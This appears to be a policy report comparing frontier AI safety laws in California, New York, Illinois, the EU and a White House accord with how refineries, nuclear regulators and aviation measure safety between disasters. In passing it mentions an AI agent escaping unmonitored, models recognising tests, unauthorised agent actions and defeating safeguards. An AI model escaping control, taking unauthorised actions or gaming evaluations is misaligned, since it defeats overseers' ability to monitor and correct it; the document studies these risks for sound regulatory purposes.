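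California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it adds, how it protects its model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

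The law doesn't specify any tests, pass marks or safeguards. For example, one of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors, but a developer only has to describe its approach to using them. A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue just above $500 million.

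The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe them "in detail". Developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois copied the ten subjects too, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to undergo a yearly independent audit start a year later. The audit is the law's main addition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first such requirement in the United States.

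### Europe and the White House

The EU AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The office can test models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

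The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to define levels of risk in measurable terms, mostly by what a model can do, and to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. They usually also have to bring in outside evaluators. Of these rules, the code comes closest to regulating a measured property of the model, but each company still chooses its own risk levels.

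President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord does commit companies to a result. They undertake to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring are working as intended, and could presumably find that they were even if a model had hacked into something that year. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor and no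 single testing method.

The table sorts the main duties by what a developer needs in order to comply.

| Duty | Where | What satisfies it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Document | Attorney general |
| Follow the framework | California, New York, Illinois | Process, including any tests the developer promised | Attorney general, plus a yearly auditor in Illinois |
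| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | California, New York, Illinois | Document containing test results | Attorney general, plus the auditor in Illinois |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | Document | State emergency agency, or New York's financial regulator |
| Register with the state | New York, Illinois | Document | State regulator |
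| Test models and reduce serious risks | EU | Process that produces measurements, with no legal pass mark | AI Office |
| Compare each model with measurable risk levels | EU, for companies that sign the code | Measured property, against the company's own limit | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators |
| Run controls and have them audited | White House accord | Process | Auditor the company chooses, and its own board |

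The federal government may be measuring models too, but the public can't see how. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The reviews follow a voluntary framework that the administration had not published when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release in September, so outsiders don't know what pass mark, if any, it contains.

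### What the Illinois auditor will look at

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The audit improves on California's law, under which nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it follows its framework, but whether the audit makes models safer depends on what the company promised.

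Two hypothetical developers test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. The first promises extra safeguards if a model correctly answers 60 percent of a set of expert questions, and the second promises them at 95 percent. Both then release models that score 80 percent. Only the first adds the extra safeguards, but an auditor could find both developers fully compliant because each followed its own framework.

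The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, a limitation that inspectors in American meat plants also had.

The auditor will be fairly independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and can restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises. The report the state receives may have passages blacked out to protect trade secrets or security.

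Such audits could still prevent some accidents. If a company's framework promises the kind of monitoring that OpenAI admitted it lacked before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor can discover, before any agent escapes, that the monitoring isn't happening. The audits are weaker against risks the company left out of its framework.

### Few developers, unstable technology

When results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommend prescribing technology if firms are similar and stable, and requiring them to make plans if they are not. There are only a few frontier developers, and they train similar models on similar hardware, but their technology changes every few months.

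The three state laws reflect the changing technology far more than the similarity among companies. Lawmakers could have studied a handful of companies and ordered all of them to adopt the same safeguards, as the 1998 health proposal would have done with its 69 features, but none of the laws does this. SB 53 even directs a state department to reconsider every year which models and companies the law should cover. The laws are closer to a list of topics for a document that each company writes itself, so they aren't checklists of controls in the strict sense.

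But unstable technology explains only part of this. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is largely ordinary cybersecurity, where some basic safeguards have remained useful for years. The scheme would therefore favour uniform rules for weight security, such as requiring two employees to approve any copying of the weights, and planning duties for the rest. The state laws instead make weight security another subject for the framework to describe.

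The small number of companies would also make planning rules easier to enforce well. The US Department of Agriculture couldn't review thousands of meat plants' plans in reasonable time, but a few specialists could read every frontier developer's framework closely and send back the weak ones. This is the main advantage of having so few companies to regulate, but none of the three states gives an official the power to reject a framework as inadequate. New York's new office comes closest, because it can require developers to report more.

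### How the general duties disappeared

Earlier bills in California and New York tried to regulate the danger itself. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after she and lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text, and the new text doesn't include the ban.

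The two governors gave different reasons. In his veto message, Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". We would expect this sort of complaint if the scarcity explanation is right, and cyber regulators seldom made it when they wrote their rules. But he wanted evidence about where AI was heading rather than a count of past harm. He also had other objections, including that the bill covered models based on their size and cost even if nobody used them for anything risky.

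Hochul's reason was legal certainty. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The court that threw out the FTC's order against LabMD had made a similar complaint. Missing data contributes to this vagueness, because a legislature that knew how often models caused harm could replace "unreasonable risk" with a number. Without that data, it can keep the vague standard or drop it. California and New York both dropped it, though the opening findings of both laws still say that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", which neither law requires them to do.

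Bargaining also shaped the laws. Lawmakers removed RAISE's original requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The later amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California, according to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted frameworks as an industry best practice. The state therefore required what the large companies were already doing, much as British officials had based their security code on the practices of Shell and BT.

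Missing data can't explain the removal of the audits, the lower fines, or the White House's opposition to a Utah bill that required little more than safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2026 the administration called that bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Since even process duties can meet strong resistance, better data would not necessarily have led American legislators to regulate outcomes.

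General duties may yet return in federal law. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Do process duties produce evidence?

Some researchers think governments should start with process duties because so little is known. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments which demand strong evidence before acting will neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. AI companies also control much of the evidence, and they could delay regulation by calling for more research, as the tobacco industry did. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to begin with rules that generate evidence, such as registration, risk assessments,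 outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. These rules need less proof of harm in advance because their purpose is to find out how much harm there is.

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors reached a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want policy both to follow the evidence and to produce more of it. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, publishing more about safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Some of the co-authors had led the working group whose principles SB 53's findings endorse.

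The argument is persuasive only if the resulting documents contain information researchers can use, and the state laws are uneven in requiring it. They require developers to summarise test results but don't prescribe a common test. If one company reports a score on a virology exam and another reports that its experts consider the risk low, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to collect but not to compare. California and New York don't protect outside researchers who test a model without the company's permission, though California does protect employees who report dangers. The states will also keep companies' assessments of internal use confidential, even though some of the most serious known incidents happened during internal testing.

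These gaps are reasons to improve process duties, not abandon them. A legislature could require every developer to run the same few tests and publish the scores, without first deciding which score is too high. After several years, it might know enough to set a limit. New York's office must recommend changes to the law annually from 2028, and Illinois will do the same from 2029, so both states have at least a regular process for using what they learn.

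Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum make a different case for planning rules in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, and they compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore while a person holds the other end. The argument from variety is strong for AI in general, since a hiring tool has little in common with a self-driving car. It is weaker for frontier developers, who resemble one another, so the case for them rests mostly on the pace of change. Management-based regulation also needs someone to enforce it, as a leash needs someone to hold it. California has an attorney general who can sue after a violation, but no inspectors who regularly visit developers.

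Critics of planning rules expect companies to produce the paperwork without changing what they do. The law professor Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that this had happened with privacy, where companies could point to policies, training and impact assessments as proof of compliance while doing little to protect people's data.

An AI law in New York City gives the critics some support. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated hiring tools have had to publish yearly independent audits showing how often the tools select people of each sex and race. The audits measure a result, but the law doesn't limit how unequal the result may be. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 published audits among 391 employers. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers couldn't tell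 how many of those without a published audit were breaking the law.

Frontier developers are unlikely to escape in quite the same way, because they are few and famous, and the laws identify them by revenue and computing power. It is more likely that every company will file its documents on time but the documents will be vague. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage vagueness. A prosecutor can much more easily prove that a developer broke a promise to stop training above a certain test score than a promise to take "appropriate measures". Companies' lawyers already try to keep glaring weaknesses out of written cyber risk assessments, and the same caution would lead them to keep precise numbers out of AI frameworks.

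### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Some frameworks do tie commitments to what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Like the bottle-cap test, these thresholds can be applied without waiting for harm, because testers can measure a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it.

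In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The measurement therefore led to a restriction that OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid.

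However, OpenAI wrote its own threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and chose what to do next. The Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote the bottle-cap test and its pass mark, and any laboratory that follows the instructions can repeat the test. OpenAI's threshold is also a description rather than a number. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Honest experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

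When a model crosses a threshold, someone also has to assess controls. Once OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, somebody had to judge whether those safeguards were adequate. That judgment is as hard for an AI auditor as for an inspector reading a pipeline operator's security plan.

A company can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones overtake it. The objection is that competition tempts companies to cut corners, so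 a pledge that lapses under competition is likely to lapse when it is most needed. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but the law doesn't prevent such changes. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's approval. It is also unclear whether the law applied to the pledge, because Anthropic had published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a company keeps its strictest promises in a separate voluntary document, the attorney general may be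 unable to enforce them under the law's provision on frameworks.

European officials have more influence, because companies that sign the code must send their frameworks to the AI Office, which can challenge them as inadequate. In the United States, Anthropic has proposed writing a threshold into federal law. Its draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

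A company could no longer move that threshold by itself. But the government would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented event was likely enough to count as foreseeable, and for that it would need test results or near misses. Outside evaluators would have to review each developer regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours, which should supply some of that evidence. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on its final wording, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

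As of 2 December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats will control both houses from January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks. However, any law would probably need the signature of a president who has preferred voluntary frameworks.

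## How do other hazardous industries measure safety between disasters?

Refineries, nuclear plants and airlines also have too few disasters to learn from, so they count smaller events as well. Choosing events that are related to disasters is difficult, and the oil company BP chose badly at its refinery in Texas City, Texas.

### A record year for safety

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around nearby office trailers and injured another 180.

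BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by its injury rate, the number of injuries for a given amount of work. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), managers told BP's head of refining in July 2004 that the rate was the "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 might also be the best ever.

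Most workplace injuries come from falls, vehicles and similar accidents that hurt one person at a time. Preventing explosions depends on what engineers call process safety, which includes sound pipes, working alarms and correct procedures. A refinery can prevent many falls while its pipes corrode, and this is roughly what happened at BP's Texas City refinery. Leaks from its equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP recorded these leaks but didn't use them to manage the refinery.

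BP's senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. They raised the site's bonuses after a year in which three workers died. Yet a refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". So some people at BP knew about the danger, but the measure that counted towards bonuses didn't reflect it.

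The government's workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. CSB concluded that this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious class at the refinery and fined BP $21 million.

BP also followed the CSB's recommendation to set up an outside panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of good process safety. This gave the company "a false sense of confidence", though BP was "not alone" in relying on injury rates, according to the panel. The panel also warned that a long period without an accident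 can make people complacent.

The refinery could have learned more from its near misses. In the five years before the explosion, workers filled the same tower above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. They didn't report these events, and managers didn't look for them in the computer records. Eight earlier incidents had involved the same vent system, and three of them weren't in any BP database.

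### Four tiers of warning

In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for measuring process safety. The union walked out in 2009 because it thought the drafting committee was unbalanced. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It sorts events into four tiers, and some of the examples here are from Texas City.

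| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | The 2005 explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak burns a worker, who needs medical treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Workers fill a tower beyond its safe limit, or an inspector finds a pipe wall that is too thin |
| 4 | Lapses in discipline and management | An inspection of safety-critical equipment is overdue |

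Tiers 1 and 2 are mostly lagging indicators, and Tiers 3 and 4 are mostly leading ones. Companies divide the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events by hours worked to compare large sites with small ones.

However, that comparison is often uninformative. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) reported an estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have only one or two Tier 1 events a year. About 80 percent of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers. At many sites, the annual rate would have to at least double before anyone could tell the change from chance.

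Even a doubling of risk is easy to miss in a single year's event count. Suppose a refinery averages one Tier 1 event a year, and its risk then doubles. If events occur independently, there is still a 41 percent chance that it will record one event or none the following year, which would look normal or even good to its managers.

Tiers 3 and 4 should supply more events, but the first edition of the standard gave no common definitions for them. One refinery might count every pipe reading outside the limit, while another counts only readings that require an immediate repair. Each refinery can track its own trend, but their counts can't be compared. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, still describes these tiers as intended for internal use at individual sites.

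The lower tiers are useful as a warning only if they predict the upper ones. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains the reasoning: minor incidents come before major ones, so an increase in minor incidents may mean that a major one is near. In 2012, CSB's evaluation still called for data to test how well each indicator predicts. *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Forest, 2012) proposed statistical tests for this but assumed that leading indicators are predictive "by definition". Defining overdue inspections as a leading indicator doesn't show that sites with more of them have more explosions.

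Texas City fits the theory, since leaks increased by 52 percent in the two years before the year of the explosion. But we are looking at those leaks because the refinery exploded. To judge the indicator, we would also need to know how many refineries had a similar increase in leaks but did not explode.

Texas City also shows why Tier 4 measures can be hard to interpret. The refinery tracked the share of process safety tasks that staff completed, such as repairs recommended after an inspection. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible noted that the fall came after the measure was removed from the bonus formula. Staff may have stopped doing the work or only stopped recording it. Consultants who surveyed the refinery warned of a tendency to "check the box" and then forget the risk, so some of the tasks counted in the 95 percent may have done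 little for safety.

### Scoring a near miss at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, counts near misses and also calculates how close each one came to disaster. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Through the programme, the NRC looks for precursors to core damage, which occurs when a reactor's fuel overheats because too little cooling water reaches it.

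Nuclear plant operators have to report certain failures and unsafe conditions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff review these reports, along with their own inspectors' findings, and discard minor events. Under the NRC's screening rules, for example, they discard a pump failure that briefly leaves only one system without a backup. In 2024 operators filed 165 reports, of which the staff discarded 141 and analysed the other 24 (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

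The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has computer models of the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. To assess a real event, an analyst finds the sequences it had begun, marks the equipment that failed as failed in the model, and examines which safeguards remained to prevent an accident.

**Computing the probability.** The analyst then calculates how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. The analyst gives even equipment that worked that day its usual chance of failure, because the aim is to measure how much the plant was relying on luck.

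In a simplified, invented example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and its main emergency generator fails to start. The fuel will overheat only if three more things go wrong. The spare generator fails 1 time in 50, a pump that needs no electricity fails 1 time in 20, and the crew fails to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10. If these failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is:

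1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The storm is therefore a precursor, but not a significant one.

Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the total reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose a group of reactors has ten precursors like this one in 1,000 reactor-years. The expected number of core damage accidents is 10 × 1/10,000, or 1/1,000. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of one in a million per reactor-year.

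If the same reactors had no accidents and nobody had studied their near misses, the rule of three could show only that the accident rate was probably below 3 in 1,000. The precursor estimate is 3,000 times lower than that limit because it draws on engineering knowledge about pumps and generators, so it is only as reliable as that knowledge.

### What the score leaves out

The multiplication in the storm example assumes that the failures are independent. If a manufacturing defect stopped the main generator, the spare may well have the same defect. Raising the spare's chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5 raises the overall probability tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, which makes the event a significant precursor. The whole increase comes from changing one assumption about a kind of shared failure that engineers have seldom observed.

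The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was one such shared failure. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to insulation, and the fire burned through cables serving many safety systems. A model that treated those systems as independent would have given a near-zero probability of losing them together. Worse, if a model leaves out a route to core damage, analysts using it may discard an event that nearly led to disaster that way.

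Adding the scores can also count the same risk twice. Suppose the hypothetical storm happens 500 times and the main generator fails in 10 of them, or 1 in 50. The generator starts in the other 490, but each grid loss still scores 1/50 × 1/10,000, or two in a million, which is enough to make it a precursor.

| | Storms | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main generator starts | 490 | 0.000002 | 0.00098 |
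| Main generator fails | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00100 |
| **Sum of scores** | 500 | | **0.00198** |

The true expected number of accidents in 500 storms is 500 × 0.000002, or 0.001, so the sum is almost double what it should be. The 490 lower scores already include the chance of the main generator failing, and the ten higher scores count that risk again. Analysts can correct for this by counting only one stage of each sequence. A subtler overlap arises when they use the same plant records both to find precursors and to estimate how often generators fail.

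Precursors are more common than accidents, but a few severe ones still dominate the total. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, counts 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 exceeded the one-in-a-million threshold, 26 exceeded one in a thousand, and three exceeded one in ten, including the Browns Ferry fire. Even if we give every event the lowest score its category allows, those three make up 84 percent of the sum. An estimate from a few quiet years could therefore be far too low.

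These weaknesses matter less when the NRC uses the scores to rank events, because an error that affects every score in the same way leaves their order unchanged. The scores are also better suited to estimating risk across the industry than at any one plant. From the start, the programme's main purpose was to estimate the risk from all operating reactors together, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

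The NRC's strategic plan in the late 1990s set a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year across the industry (NRC, 1999). There were 26 such events between 1969 and 2005, or about 0.7 a year. The goal works much like a limit on outcomes, but officials can check it every year without waiting for a meltdown.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The NRC can require a plant to report a failed generator, and its inspectors may find the failure even if the plant doesn't report it. Many near misses in aviation leave less evidence. If a tired pilot misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake a few seconds later, only the crew may know about it.

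In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. The United crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports to penalise anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

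Reporting also protects pilots from some penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other in the previous five years. In exchange for giving up some punishments, the FAA learns about mistakes, most of which would otherwise have stayed secret.

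Texas City's managers did nearly the opposite in 2004, when they responded to poor compliance by punishing more rule-breaking to build a "culture of discipline". The refinery admitted in its own plan the following year that staff were not reporting every incident, "in fear of consequences". The managers' policy did spare honest mistakes, as the aviation scheme does, but workers had to trust their managers to decide which mistakes were honest. Pilots, by contrast, send their reports to an organisation that doesn't employ, license or discipline them.

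NASA has received more than two million reports, but nobody can use them to calculate the risk of an accident, or even a reliable rate of near misses. Reporting is voluntary, and the promise of leniency affects what people choose to report. A pilot who flies at the wrong height has much more reason to file if air traffic control can see the mistake than if nobody could have noticed it. As with cyber incidents, better detection would probably bring in more reports even if pilots made no more mistakes. Two pilots and a controller may also report the same event separately. NASA warns that its figures are at best a minimum for the number of events that occur.

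The reports are most useful for finding hazards. One clear account of a confusing chart can be enough for the FAA to correct it, even if many other pilots misread it and never reported it. To measure rates, airlines can use the data that aircraft record on every flight. An airline can divide the number of landings that were too fast by its total number of landings to get a rate that doesn't depend on whether pilots report their mistakes. But the recorded data often can't show why the crew flew the way they did.

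### Do small accidents and disasters have the same causes?

The use of minor events as warnings goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that preventing accidents at the bottom would also make the serious ones at the top rarer.

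Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records no longer exist. But even an accurate ratio wouldn't justify the conclusion, because knowing how often different accidents occur doesn't establish that they have the same causes.

In a hypothetical refinery, falls cause 280 minor injuries and one serious one, while leaks cause 10 minor injuries and nine serious ones. Overall, there are 29 minor injuries for every serious one, as Heinrich claimed. If a campaign halves the number of falls, minor injuries drop from 290 to 150, or by 48 percent, but expected serious injuries drop only from 10 to 9.5, or by 5 percent. Managers who judge safety by minor injuries might believe they had made the refinery nearly twice as safe.

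Defenders of the triangle can reasonably reply that careless management could make both falls and explosions more likely, even if their immediate causes differ. If so, a company that is good at preventing falls should also be good at preventing explosions, and injury rates would be a useful warning of explosion risk.

*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) compared everyday safety with major accidents at 1,086 American facilities that stored dangerous chemicals. It matched each facility's injuries and illnesses between 1996 and 2000 with its record of serious chemical accidents. It also adjusted for the amount and danger of the chemicals on site, since a very hazardous plant might have more explosions but also more automation, and so fewer workers exposed to everyday injuries. The study found only weak evidence that facilities with good everyday safety had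 fewer major accidents.

That result counts against using injury rates as BP did, though major accidents were uncommon enough that the study could have missed a modest link. It is weaker evidence against API's tiers, because the study compared everyday injuries with chemical accidents, whereas the tiers compare small leaks with large ones, which are more likely to share causes.

Evidence from mining gives more support to Heinrich's triangle. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. They found that establishments with more of the less severe injuries were more likely to have a death later. This doesn't necessarily contradict the chemical study. Most deaths in mines involve one or two people and everyday hazards such as vehicles, machinery and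 falling rock, which also cause many lesser injuries. An explosion at a chemical plant usually begins with the failure of equipment that has caused no earlier injuries.

Heinrich's wording was narrower than later uses of the triangle. His ratio described 330 accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. On that reading, a worker's harmless slips on a staircase are a warning that he may one day break his leg there, but they don't help predict whether the refinery will explode. The United crew's escape was a warning of the TWA crash in this narrower sense, because both crews made the same mistake on the same approach to the same airport.

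The NRC's method scores an event only if it completed part of a known route to core damage. A generator that fails to start may score highly even though nobody is hurt, while a worker's broken arm scores nothing. The NRC can do this only because engineers have spent decades mapping the ways a reactor can fail. An industry without that knowledge has to guess which of its minor events could lead to a disaster.

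## Which leading indicators could stand in for missing outcomes in cybersecurity and AI?

Regulators of hacking and AI have no such map of the routes to disaster, but they can put a leading indicator to four tests before they base a rule on it:

1. **Known link to harm.** Firms or models that score worse go on to suffer or cause more harm.
2. **Enough events.** Whatever the regulator counts happens often enough for a real change to stand out from chance.
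3. **Comparability.** The same number means the same thing at two different firms.
4. **Resistance to gaming.** A firm can't easily improve its score without becoming safer.

BP's injury rate gave managers plenty of events to count and compare, but it was a poor indicator of explosion risk. An indicator's link to harm is also the hardest test to apply, because checking it requires the outcome data that regulators lack, so the ratings below are judgements.

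| Candidate | Link to harm | Enough events | Comparability | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and contain an intrusion | Plausible, but losses rose as it improved | For a sector, seldom for one firm | Weak | Weak |
| Penetration tests that imitate real attackers | Plausible | Few tests, many steps in each | Weak | Fair |
| National indicators of whether defenders are gaining | Unclear | Yes | Not meant for single firms | Fair |
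| Unauthorised actions per hour of AI agent operation | Plausible | Yes | Only with common definitions | Weak if developers count their own |
| Unauthorised actions in tests | Plausible | Yes | Good if one body runs the same test | Weak if models recognise the test |
| Capability scores | One-sided | Yes | Good on the same test and budget | Fair |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Partial | Few | Good with the same testers | Fair |
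| Paired risk and control indicators | Better than either alone | Depends on the pair | Depends on the pair | Depends on who sets the levels |

### How long intruders stay

The longer an intruder goes unnoticed, the more time they have to find valuable data. In *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, Healey (2024) called detection time perhaps the best existing indicator of how defenders are doing. The average at the time was seven to ten days, and he suggested a worldwide target of under 24 hours by 2030.

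Companies appear to be detecting and ejecting intruders much faster than they used to. According to *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025), the security company Mandiant found that this took more than 400 days in 2011 and now takes about a dozen. Ransomware gangs shorten the average because they announce themselves, but the improvement remains after analysts allow for that.

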